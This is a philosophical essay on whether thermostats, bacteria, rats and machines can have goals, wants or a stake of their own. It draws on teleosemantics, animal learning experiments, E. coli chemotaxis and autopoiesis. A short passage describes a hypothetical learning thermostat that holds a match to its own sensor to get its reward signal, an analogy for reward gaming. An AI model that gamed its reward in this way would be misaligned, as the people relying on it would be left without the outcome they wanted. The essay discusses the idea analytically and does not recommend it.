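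Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call describes (there is food here now) and directs (come here and eat). It brings the chicks to the food without their having to form a belief about it, consult a desire to eat, and work out what to do. Millikan names these *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. She considers them more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, because a state that only describes or only directs is useless to an animal that can't combine facts with goals.

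For Millikan, the descriptive content of a representation is whatever must be true for its user to do its job in the way that kept such users in existence. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this kind of account with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call and look up at another. Running into a tree is the right response to a leopard and looking up is the right response to an eagle, so the first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle. By the same reasoning, the magnetosomes represent the direction of oxygen-free water rather than north, since swimming north does a bacterium no good in itself.

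The thermostat fits this account fairly well. Running a heater is the right response to a cold room, and manufacturers keep making thermostats because they keep rooms warm. So the bend in the strip can describe the room as too cold and direct the heater to come on, and when the match heats the strip, it describes the room wrongly. McCarthy's thermostat had three beliefs and a separate goal, but here a single state both describes the room and directs the heating. That state doesn't represent a warm room as a goal, just as the hen's call doesn't represent a well-fed chick as one.

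The dial is the best candidate for a represented goal. Like a shopping list, a setting of 20 °C specifies how things should be, so if the room doesn't match it, the room has to change. The setting also combines with the strip's reading to decide what happens, which is faintly like a desire combining with a belief. In an old thermostat with a metal coil, though, turning the dial simply rotates the coil, and the switch responds to the coil's total angle. The dial can combine with only one reading and influence only one switch.

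Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to challenge Millikan's theory of representation. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that red things produce. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spread only because this habit keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the inner state means there are no snorf here. Pietroski thinks it is obvious that the kimu want to see red. They would hurry towards a red flag even if it were planted in a crowd of snorf.

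Millikan accepts the implication and argues that we shouldn't confuse what a state represents with what causes it. A tortoise may recognise food as food, even though it can't see nourishment. But the kimu are a harder case, because a modern kimu might never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. An animal need not desire the benefit that explains why its desire evolved; liking sugar, for example, doesn't mean wanting to survive a famine.

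These theories also make content depend on history. On the usual version, a torpedo assembled by accident in a scrapyard would have no functions, so it could never be wrong about a ship. Donald Davidson imagined the human equivalent, Swampman, an exact replica of himself produced by a chance collision of particles. Most people would say that Swampman can want things. Some defenders reply that he only appears to, while others define functions without reference to the past.

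Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding Millikan's claim about simple representations to the core of teleosemantic theories implies that every representation both describes and directs, including the human beliefs that were supposed to be purely descriptive. If he is right, we can't distinguish the thermostat from ourselves by saying that its single state both describes and directs.

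Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), emphasizes what an animal can do with its information. A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, which is often the first sign of a striking toad. Other organisms can exploit this kind of link between one cue and one response. Some female fireflies, for example, imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that come to mate. An animal that tracks the same thing by several cues is harder to fool. Sterelny reserves the term *decoupled representation* for states that track some feature of the world without being tied to any particular response. An animal that knows where a rival stores its food can raid the store, keep away from it, or wait until the rival leaves.

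The bend in the thermostat's strip isn't decoupled, because it is tied to the heater as tightly as a puff of air is tied to running. Dennett's enriched thermostat comes much closer to decoupling, because it can use its information about the cold to order fuel as well as to burn it. Sterelny also distinguished preferences from drives. On his view, a drive can motivate an animal that doesn't represent what would satisfy it. Thirst, for example, can keep an animal moving until it drinks, even if the animal has no representation of water.

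### Acting without representing

Tyler Burge thinks that most of these theories find representations where there are none. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he holds that we should attribute representations only where they contribute to a distinctively psychological explanation. We can already explain a bacterium's movements by what it is sensitive to, how it responds, and how the response helps it survive. Saying that it represents oxygen adds only a new word for its sensitivity.

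Burge also argues that accuracy is different from usefulness. Millikan herself observes that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. By biological standards it is working very well. If blinking represented an approaching object, it would be wrong most of the time while doing exactly what it is for. Burge infers that we can't derive a standard of accuracy from a standard of biological success. Millikan replies that the content depends only on the occasions when blinking did some good, however rare. This gives the blink a content, but it doesn't show that we need the content to explain the blink.

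Burge holds that representation begins with perception, and that perception begins with *constancies*, which allow an animal to respond to how things are in the world even as the stimulation of its senses varies. When a friend walks away from you, for example, her image on your retina shrinks, but she doesn't seem to shrink because your visual system separates her size from her distance. A thermostat has no such capacity, so it can't distinguish a match held near its sensor from a heat wave. A thermostat with sensors in every corner of the room might be able to discount the match, and it would have a better claim to be tracking the room's temperature.

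In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Burge argues that agency is older than representation. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, swims by beating its cilia in coordination. The whole organism swims, whereas digestion is a process inside it. Swimming can also serve the organism's needs well or badly. Burge counts the swimming as action, even though the paramecium perceives nothing and has no beliefs or desires.

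Marc Artiga replies that Burge's case against explaining simple organisms in this way begs the question. Other defenders of functional theories accept constancies as a requirement and try to build them into their theories. Garson objects that a central part of Peter Schulte's attempt is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's appeal to learning.

Burge's position is attractive to anyone who wants to credit bacteria with some agency but not with minds. It allows that a paramecium acts and that its action can fail, but it reserves preference for creatures that can represent what they prefer. But perceptual constancies are about perceiving what is there, and an animal might perceive a food cup perfectly well without knowing how to get to it.

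### The chicks and the cup

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes two ways of controlling behaviour, a distinction that comes from psychology and is now standard in research on learning machines too. In *goal-directed control*, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, a system represents how good each outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. It then combines the two. The expected value of an action $a$ is

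$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

where $V(o)$ is the value of outcome $o$ and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ will produce it. In *habitual control*, the system stores only a value for the action itself, learned from how well it has worked in the past. In normal conditions the two may produce exactly the same behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either what the action leads to or what the outcome is worth.

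Wayne Hershberger changed what the action led to. In *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986), he took chicks that had learned to feed from a particular cup and put them in a runway where the cup moved whenever they did, in the same direction and twice as far. Suppose the cup is two metres away. If the chick walks one metre toward it, the cup moves off by two metres, and is now three metres away. If the chick turns round and walks two metres in the other direction, the cup follows for four metres and arrives beside it. In general, when the chick moves a distance $d$ toward the cup, the gap $g$ changes to

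$$g' = g + d$$

whereas in an ordinary runway it would change to $g - d$. The chick had only to walk away from its food to get it. But the chicks kept running after the cup, and training did very little to change this.

A chick that chose its movements by their results would have had many chances to correct itself, since each step forward visibly put the food further away. The simplest explanation is that the sight of food triggers approach, which normally works. A pushmi-pullyu representation would be rigid in the same way, because it gives the chick no separate fact about the cup to combine with a new way of reaching it. The chicks may have seen the cup accurately and been hungry for the food in it, but in this runway at least, they could not use the fact that walking away brought the food closer. They might have more easily learned some other action less closely tied to feeding.

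The thermostat would do no better. If an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner, the air conditioner comes on at 19.5 °C, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps it running indefinitely.

### Rats and spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whatever they did. Then, without any lever pressing, they used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free pellets. This lowered the value of the food that had preceded the illness, and the rats learned to refuse it.

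Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came. The pellets had to be withheld because, if spoiled ones had come out, the rats might have stopped pressing in response to the nasty result, which an animal acting only from habit could also learn to do. Without pellets, the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. The rats that had gone off the food they used to earn pressed less than the rats that had gone off the free food.

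The second kind of pellet controls for the possibility that illness makes a rat less eager in general, or that a box that reminds it of spoiled food puts it off doing anything there. Both groups had been ill, and both had eaten both foods in the box. They differed in whether the spoiled food was the one that pressing had produced. To respond to that difference, a rat has to connect two things it learned separately, that the lever gives these pellets and that these pellets are bad. In the formula, $V(o)$ has fallen, and $EV(a)$ falls with it before the rat has tried the action again.

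Adams found a limit to this the following year. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing cut down when he spoiled the food, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing much as before, even though they too refused to eat it. With enough practice, an action aimed at a result seems to become a habit that the lever sets off. Henry Yin and colleagues (2004) later damaged rats' dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and found that even after long training these rats pressed less for spoiled food. So the two kinds of control apparently depend on partly different parts of the brain, and the habit doesn't simply replace the knowledge that pressing produces food.

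The effect of long training is less clear in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that volunteers who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack they no longer wanted, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments in which extended training did not produce habits.

The rats with 500 pellets show that an animal may act on a represented outcome in some actions but not others, or in the same action in some months but not others. These rats still preferred good food to spoiled food, but their pressing no longer expressed that preference, just as someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may drive to the office out of habit.

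The thermostat only appears to pass the rats' test. If someone turns the dial from 20 °C down to 15 °C, it stops heating at once, without having to learn that warmth has lost its value. But turning the dial directly changes the threshold at which the switch closes, as though Adams and Dickinson had weakened the connection between the lever and the paw. The rats changed their pressing because of something they had learned about food while there was no lever to press. The thermostat has no separate information about what the heater does, so it would operate the same way if an air conditioner were connected in the heater's place.

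### Wanting as a kind of learning

The experiments make a good case that some rats sometimes represent what they are working for. Timothy Schroeder thinks not all wanting has to be like that, though he agrees that it requires representation. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that desires have three familiar effects. They move us to act, they make us pleased or displeased with how things turn out, and they determine what we find rewarding. Schroeder defines desire by the third effect, whereas most philosophers define it by the first.

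By a reward he doesn't mean a treat. An event is a reward for an organism if representing that event tends to produce a particular kind of learning signal, which strengthens whatever connections led up to it. In the simplest models the signal is the difference between the reward that came, $r$, and the reward expected, $\hat{r}$, and each connection $w$ that was active changes in proportion:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - \hat{r})$$

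where $\alpha$ sets how fast the system learns. In mammals, Schroeder identifies this signal with the release of dopamine by certain cells in the midbrain. To want something to be the case, then, is to have a capacity to represent that it is the case, and for that representation to count as a reward in this sense.

One reason to prefer this definition is that we want many things that we could never act on. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. If such creatures are possible, then being moved to act can't be what wanting consists in. Another reason is that a single system in the brain seems to lie behind all three effects. (How far wanting something can come apart from enjoying it is a question about caring.)

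The theory excludes the thermostat because, even if the dial represents 20 °C, the device doesn't learn from the room reaching that temperature. The theory also excludes some things that do learn. Björn Brembs and colleagues (2002) kept a single neuron from the sea slug *Aplysia* in a dish and gave it a puff of dopamine each time it became active in a certain way. The neuron became easier to activate. This is a kind of reward learning, but the neuron doesn't represent anything as being the case, so on Schroeder's account it doesn't want anything.

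The theory's implications for worms are less clear. Worms may well have the learning signal, since the effect of experience on their food choices seemed to depend on dopamine. Whether they also represent that they have found the better food depends on the earlier disputes about representation. Millikan would accept that they do, but Burge would not, because he thinks that a worm without perceptual constancies represents nothing.

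Suppose a thermostat has to get the bedroom to 20 °C by seven in the morning and learns when to start the heater. Each time it succeeds, a signal makes it more likely to choose that starting time again. According to Schroeder's theory, if this thermostat represents the room as being at 20 °C, then it wants the room to be at 20 °C. It does differ from a plain thermostat in a way that bears on wanting, because reaching 20 °C affects what it does on later mornings, and a plain thermostat doesn't learn. Some people will still take this implication as a reason to reject the theory.

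That may not be a good enough reason to draw the line at learning. Suppose a drug stops all learning in a person's brain for an hour. If she is thirsty, she will surely still want a glass of water. Schroeder can answer that her brain still treats water as a reward, and that the drug only keeps the reward signal from having its usual effect. But then the signal matters more than the learning, and we need to know why a signal that produces no learning should amount to wanting. The appeal to dopamine doesn't help much. Even if one system produces wanting in humans, inferring that nothing could want without such a system would repeat Helmut's reasoning about blue eyes.

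Learning doesn't solve the problem of the match either. A learning thermostat with an arm and a box of matches may eventually try holding a lit match under its own sensor. Because this raises the signal, the thermostat will learn to strike matches at seven every morning in a freezing room. If its inner state represents the room, it will be getting its reward without getting what it wants. This can happen to people too. Someone who wants her colleagues to like her may find flattery very rewarding and seek more of it. But if she overhears what they really think of her, she will realise that she never had what she wanted. The thermostat can't make a similar discovery, because its only source of information is the sensor under the match.

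## Must something be at stake for the system itself?

The thermostat that learned to hold matches under its own sensor isn't harmed by the freezing room, but a rat that found a way to stop feeling hungry without eating would starve. Several philosophers and biologists think this difference matters more than learning or representation. In their view, a system can't have a purpose of its own, let alone care about anything, unless it has its own stake in what happens.

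### Jonas on need

A thermostat left in a drawer for ten years is still a thermostat, because it doesn't have to do anything to continue existing. A bacterium, however, has to keep taking in matter and energy to replace its proteins as they break down. If this activity stops for good, the bacterium no longer exists, and only decaying chemicals remain.

Jonas, who denied that a self-steering torpedo has a purpose, based his own account of purpose on the contrast between organisms and inanimate things such as stones. Hverven and Netland (2021) reconstruct his argument in *Projection or encounter?*. A stone stays the same stone as long as it consists of the same matter, but an organism keeps exchanging its matter with its surroundings. Its identity must therefore lie in a form that it maintains by its own activity. Because the organism can fail to maintain this form, there is something it has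 to do, and some conditions are good or bad for it. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "to be is its intrinsic goal".

This goal is a process that has to continue, so Jonas's own objection that the 1943 definition makes death the goal of life doesn't apply to it. Jonas also held that organisms are *concerned* with their own existence, extending to all living things an idea that his teacher Martin Heidegger had applied to humans. Hverven and Netland point out that concern in this tradition is a kind of practical engagement and doesn't have to be conscious.

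Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is better put in terms of repair. An organism rebuilds itself where it would otherwise fall apart, whereas someone else has to repair a thermostat. The contrast is less sharp if it rests on whether a thing must stay active to survive, because bacteria can survive for years in a laboratory freezer while doing almost nothing, and a thermostat in a damp cellar rusts. Frozen bacteria still fit the repair account, because the freezer protects them from damage they would otherwise have to repair.

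### Autopoiesis and adaptivity

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more technical description of how living things rebuild themselves. A system is *autopoietic* (self-producing) if its processes make the components that carry them out, including a boundary that holds those components together. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. The bedroom thermostat and its heater produce warmth but not their own parts.

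Maturana and Varela explicitly excluded purpose from their original theory. Following Jonas, Andreas Weber and Varela added it in 2002, arguing that a self-producing system has a point of view from which things matter.

Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) thought this argument was incomplete, because self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell can keep going as long as its energy reserve is above zero. It is producing itself whether the reserve is 90 or 5. Nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes the lower reserve worse for the cell while the cell is alive.

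Di Paolo therefore added a requirement that he called *adaptivity*. Let $v$ be the system's distance from the limit beyond which it can't continue. An adaptive system, in at least some circumstances, responds to the direction in which it is heading:

$$v \text{ small and } \frac{dv}{dt} < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it acts so that } \frac{dv}{dt} \ge 0 \text{ before } v = 0$$

If a cell starts swimming when its reserve falls to 20 but stays put when its reserve rises to 20, it responds differently to the same reserve level depending on whether things are getting worse or better.

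Adaptivity does add something, but it concerns how a system responds to its stake rather than whether it has one. A sleeping dog in a room filling with carbon monoxide is getting worse off, though it can't detect the gas. Similarly, a cell with a reserve of 5 seems to be badly off even if it can do nothing about it. Adaptivity is more plausibly a condition for acting on one's own behalf than for having something at stake.

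### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combine these ideas. They require an agent to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, to be the active source of what it does there, and to regulate this activity by a norm of its own. They test these conditions on five cases.

| Case | An individual? | The active source? | Meets a norm of its own? |
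|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The tremor isn't something the person does, although she is an agent in other respects.

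Being the active source is the hardest of these conditions to define. It can't be a matter of supplying the energy, because that would exclude soaring birds, as the 1943 classification did. Nor do statistics of cause and effect settle it, since a man who dives off a cliff and a man who slips off it fall in almost exactly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions under which the two sides interact. If $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of its environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions on their interaction, then

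$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The equations for $S$ and $E$ treat the system and its environment alike. The equation for $\Delta p$ is one-sided, because during some period $T$ the system's own state changes $p$, one of the conditions. The diver uses his muscles to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely, and gravity then pulls him down. The man who slips doesn't change his own conditions in this way.

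Their definition of an individual is close to autopoiesis but more general. An individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system's norms come from what the network needs to keep going. The definition doesn't strictly require metabolism, so a network of habits or of patterns of nerve activity might qualify. It excludes present-day machines because they don't sustain themselves, not because of what they are made of.

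The thermostat and heater arguably change the conditions of their interaction with the room whenever the heater turns on or off. But the switch doesn't deteriorate if somebody disconnects the heater, and the norm of 20 °C comes from whoever set the dial.

The requirement that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings is also a reply to the claim that agency depends on an observer's frame. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another, and so on without end. This is a good reason to think some things are individuals without an observer. It doesn't show that bacteria are among them, so the case for bacteria still depends on the network of processes.

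### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by turning several long filaments, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell swims fairly straight, which biologists call a *run*. When some reverse, the filaments push and pull independently and the cell *tumbles*, which points it in a largely random new direction. Lecuit (2021), in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces the track of one cell that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed under a microscope in 1972. It made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres per second, or about ten body lengths per second.

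The cell can't aim at food and can only vary how long it keeps going in one direction. According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, the cell tumbles less when the concentration of an attractive chemical is higher than it was over the past few seconds. Runs toward food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts that way. Biologists call such movement along a chemical gradient *chemotaxis*. Even a run toward food doesn't stay straight for long, because collisions with water molecules keep knocking the cell off course.

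To make the comparison, the cell needs a record of the recent past. When active, receptors in its membrane send a chemical signal that makes the motors reverse. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, they immediately become less active, so the cell keeps running. Enzymes more slowly add chemical tags called methyl groups, which make the receptors more active again. The number of tags lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so it serves as the record.

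A very simplified model shows how this works. Let $c$ be the effect of the attractive chemical, $m$ the effect of the tags, and $a$ the activity of the receptors, with a normal level $a_0$:

$$a = m - c, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k(a_0 - a)$$

If $c$ stays constant, the tags build up or come off until $a$ returns to $a_0$, so the cell tumbles at its usual rate in thin broth and in rich broth alike. If $c$ rises at a steady rate $r$, the tags never quite catch up, and the activity settles at

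$$a = a_0 - \frac{r}{k}$$

The faster conditions improve, the less the cell tumbles. Like the thermostat, the circuit that controls tumbling uses negative feedback with a set point, but its set point is a level of receptor activity. It has no set point for the amount of food or for how well the cell is doing.

Barandiaran and colleagues add that the bacterium has no access to the space it swims through. We see a cell climbing a gradient, but the cell detects only a sequence of rising and falling concentrations.

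### Sugar that the cell can't use

In 1969, the American biochemist Julius Adler asked whether bacteria respond to a chemical itself or to the benefit they get from it. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria*, whose opening pages Lecuit reprints, he describes dipping a fine glass tube of sugar solution into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*. After an hour he took the tube out, washed the outside, and spread the contents on a plate. The next day he counted the colonies that had grown to work out how many bacteria had swum into the tube.

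One mutant strain of bacteria had faults in all three genes for the enzymes that break down the sugar galactose, and another lacked those genes. Neither could use galactose, but it strongly attracted both. Glycerol didn't attract normal bacteria, even though they can live on it. They swam toward the amino acid serine but ignored pyruvate, which they make from serine and use readily. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractive chemicals directly, and that a chemical's benefit to them is neither necessary nor enough to attract them.

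The mutant near the galactose has something at stake, since it will starve if it doesn't find something it can use, but that stake doesn't steer it. This is awkward for the 2009 definition. The bacterium in the table steers by its metabolism, but Adler's bacteria didn't. Barandiaran and colleagues remark in a footnote that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the agent as an outside constraint. Taken strictly, this would mean that *E. coli* doesn't act when it swims toward galactose, which is surprising because *E. coli* is a standard example of a minimal agent.

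A defender might answer that galactose does feed normal bacteria, so approaching it usually helps to maintain them. That is true, and it probably explains why the receptors evolved. But then the mutant's movement toward galactose gets its purpose from the history of the species, and this account was meant to find purpose in how the organism works now. The human case also suggests that the footnote is too strict. People like artificially sweetened drinks, which give them almost no energy. Someone who walks to the fridge for one is plainly doing something, and she wants the drink, although her liking for sweetness doesn't depend on whether it will feed her.

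### When metabolism steers

Later research found that bacteria also move in many ways that depend on metabolism. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated the simplest protocell (a hypothetical forerunner of living cells) that could move this way. Its metabolism controls its movement, so it responds to how well that metabolism is working and doesn't need a separate system to detect food.

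If metabolism alone controlled its movement, Adler's mutant would ignore galactose and gather around glycerol. It could also approach a nutrient that none of its ancestors had met, as long as it could metabolize it, without evolving a receptor for it. The cell itself would then link its movement to its needs. For anyone who thinks that purpose requires a stake, such a cell is a much better example than the one with the galactose receptor.

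Egbert and colleagues call their model a proof of concept. It shows that a very simple metabolism can steer a cell, but not how much of the steering metabolism does in real cells. In further simulations, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that a cell that responds only to its surroundings sometimes fails to do what would prolong its life, and so does a cell that responds only to its metabolism. The first might keep moving toward a sugar when it lacks something else, and the second can't respond to a food until it has started to digest some. Experiments suggest that *E. coli* has both mechanisms, and Egbert found that a simple switch between them can be enough to combine them.

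*E. coli* probably qualifies as an agent under the 2009 definition, but only for some of its swimming. The answer depends on what happens inside the cell, so we can't determine it from the cell's path under a microscope. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this because they think judging agency by behaviour alone is much less reliable than studying the mechanism.

### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also has to keep going to exist. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each of these processes depends on another and would stop if isolated, so the flame seems to meet the definition of an individual as well as a cell does. A hurricane draws in warm, moist air, and the heat released as the moisture condenses keeps the winds going. If needing to keep going is enough for a system to have something at stake, the criterion is too broad, because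 it includes flames and hurricanes.

In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson also mention flames and hurricanes when they distinguish norms by their origin. That distinction rules out the thermostat but not the flame, because a flame needs enough oxygen without anyone having to set that condition for it.

Di Paolo's answer is adaptivity. Hverven and Netland report that in 2017 he and his colleagues left open whether flames and tornadoes are self-maintaining individuals, but saw no sign that such things can regulate their interactions with their surroundings. One might reply that a flame does regulate its air supply, because it heats the air around it, which rises and lets fresh air flow in below. Candle flames burn small and dim in orbit, where hot air doesn't rise.

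When a flame starts to fail, it gives off less heat, so the air rises more slowly and brings in less oxygen, and the flame fails faster. A hurricane that has drifted over land likewise draws in less moisture as it weakens, and it doesn't turn back toward the sea. *E. coli*, by contrast, tumbles sooner when conditions get worse and tries another direction, which makes recovery more likely. This difference in behavior doesn't depend on an observer. It seems to be the best available reply to the objection, but it makes the requirement stricter, because a system now has to regulate the conditions of its own maintenance. Self-maintenance alone isn't enough, since the flame is excluded for lacking adaptivity, and regulation alone isn't enough, since a thermostat also responds to a worsening trend by reversing it.

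López-Díaz and Gershenson object that accounts such as the 2009 one treat goal-directed self-stabilisation as sufficient for agency. This is a little unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the norm come from within the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that the word "agency" often covers. A system is *autonomous* if it regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, and *goal-directed* if it maintains what keeps it viable. It is an *agent* if it also changes its relation to its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. It is *open-ended* if it can remake the range of futures open to it, including its norms and its ways of sensing and acting.

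It is unclear whether *E. coli* anticipates anything in this sense. It runs longer when the concentration has risen, which helps only if the concentration is likely to keep rising. But it uses only a record of the last few seconds, and one could say the same of a thermostat that measures how fast a room is cooling. López-Díaz and Gershenson also ask anyone who attributes agency to a system to specify the organisation and the experiments that could show the attribution to be wrong. That seems a fair demand, and what steers a bacterium is one of the few questions on which somebody has met it.

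### Deacon's constraints and Dennett's change of mind

A flame also differs from an organism in that it uses up its fuel as fast as it can. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon made this the starting point of *Incomplete Nature* (2011). He asked how purpose could have begun in a world that had none, and looked for an answer in *constraints*, which limit how a process can unfold, as a pipe limits the flow of water.

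His simplest example is a hypothetical molecular system that he calls an *autogen*. In it, a group of molecules speed up one another's production. Left alone, they would use up their raw material or drift apart. But one by-product is a molecule that assembles itself into a shell, as the coats of some viruses do. Shell formation alone would also stop, once it had used up the loose shell molecules nearby. Here the reactions keep supplying those molecules, and the shell closes around the reactions before they run down. If something breaks the shell, the contents spill out, the reactions start again, and a new shell forms. Each process limits the other, and so helps it last longer than it would alone.

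Nothing happens inside the autogen while its shell is closed, so it is inactive, much like the thermostat in the drawer. Jonas's account didn't lead us to expect this. The case for saying the autogen has a purpose rests on its tendency to restore itself when broken. It doesn't respond to approaching danger, so Di Paolo would presumably say it isn't adaptive. Asking whether damage is bad for an autogen is a good way to test how much one is willing to derive from self-maintenance alone.

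Dennett found this line of thought persuasive late in his career. He had long explained the mind by dividing it into simpler agents, and those into simpler ones still, until each had a job that a machine could do. On that account, it didn't matter whether the parts needed anything. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he suggested that it does, because a nerve cell has to obtain energy and can die, whereas the parts of an ordinary computer get power whatever they do.

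*Desire homuncularism* generalizes this suggestion, claiming that complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler desires. (A homunculus is a little person inside the head.) One argument for it compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit as before, because its employees merely serve that goal, but a club's goals shift when it gains or loses a member, because they are a compromise between what the members want. The suggestion is that minds that really care are like the club, whose goals are made up of its members' wants.

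The comparison is helpful, but a human being is like the corporation in some respects. A person's love of chess survives even though the body replaces vast numbers of its cells every day. Hunger and tiredness are better examples of wants that arise from the condition of our parts. A club also seems a strange model for caring. If the members of a chess club all lost interest, the club would fold, but it is hard to believe the club itself would mind. *Desire homuncularism* leaves open whether clubs and nations might have moral standing.

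The other argument concerns how easily one can fool a system about its success. Holding a match to the thermostat is enough to fool it. Someone could fool a corporation with a single goal by falsifying the numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club, they would have to fool each member about something different. Goals spread over many parts are therefore more firmly about the world. *Desire homuncularism* extends this argument to AlphaGo, and perhaps to modern language models, which have rich models of a subject but goals that may be as thin as a thermostat's. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing.

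Many hard-to-fake goals probably do make a system's wants more definite, just as extra senses did for Dennett's enriched thermostat, but many separate sensors and standards could do the same without any of them caring about anything. And if caring always requires parts that care, those parts need caring parts too, and so on down to molecules. Deacon's autogen is supposed to stop this regress, since its two processes want nothing and the whole has the beginnings of a purpose. If it does, caring can arise at least once from parts that don't care, and we need a reason why this could happen among molecules but not among transistors. The claim that caring requires caring parts doesn't provide one.

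### Building machines that can fail themselves

If the trouble with machines is that nothing is at stake for them, engineers could try to change that. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials, which are easily damaged but can carry sensors throughout, and giving each robot the task of keeping its own body in working order. They thought such a machine might develop something like feelings, because animals learn about the condition of their bodies through feelings.

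Damasio also co-wrote a more formal proposal. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions, with names borrowed from Heidegger. Under *being-in-the-world*, the agent is part of its environment, so events there can change its sensors, its limbs and the rules by which it acts. Under *being-towards-death*, the agent must keep using energy to avoid drifting toward a *terminal state*, in which nothing it does makes any difference. An agent's health is the probability that it will avoid such states over some period.

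From these conditions they derive a drive to stay intact, and also a drive to keep many options open. They measure the latter by *empowerment*, which in its standard form is the most information that an agent's choice of action $A$ can carry about the state $S'$ that follows:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

An agent that can reliably bring about any one of four different states has an empowerment of two bits. In a terminal state, such as death, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that keeps its empowerment high will therefore tend to avoid death, even if it doesn't know what might kill it.

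Christov-Moore and colleagues think that care for others could develop from the same source, since helping others survive extends one's own striving beyond death. They plan to study this in simulations. The idea has some plausibility, but vulnerability doesn't generally make animals care for others. Tigers are mortal and still prey on deer, and where animals do care for their young, kinship explains more than vulnerability does.

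Their conditions may also be too easy to meet. Suppose someone builds the bedroom thermostat with a part that cracks for good if the room falls below 5 °C. Its heating now keeps it in working order, and it has a terminal state that an open window in January can bring about. Almost nobody will think the manufacturer has given it a stake of its own by using a cheaper part. Under the 2009 definition it still isn't an individual, because its activity protects the part but didn't make it and can't replace it. This suggests that the argument from need depends much less on vulnerability than on self-production. A soft robot that others assemble, charge and repair would be closer to the thermostat with the weak part than to a bacterium. A machine that rebuilt itself from materials it had found might count as an individual, since nothing in the 2009 definition rules that out.

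### Is it good to go on existing?

Even a system that produces itself may need something in order to continue without being better off for having it. Jonas connects the two by saying that an organism's activity is aimed at continuing, so stopping is a failure by its own standard. But a standard of success isn't obviously a standard of what is good. Barrett raises this problem for the whole tradition that follows Jonas, and asks whether it has brought real purpose back into biology or only found a more sophisticated way to explain why organisms appear to have it.

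A drug that kills tumour cells is bad for those cells, because they are living things that maintain themselves, even though it is very good for the patient. Saying this does not imply that the tumour minds or ought to survive. "Bad for" here describes a relation between the drug and the cells' way of staying alive, and that relation is enough to give the cells a stake of their own in a thin biological sense. Whether anyone should take that stake into account is a question for ethics.

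Barrett also asks whether a norm can be purely proscriptive, meaning that it only rules things out. The need to survive rules out whatever would kill the organism, but it leaves many ways to live. The worms that favoured one bacterium could have lived on the other. If staying alive is the only standard, both foods meet it, and the worm's preference is related to its stake only insofar as better food makes death less likely. Much of what animals and people want has little to do with avoiding danger, and the argument from need explains these wants least.

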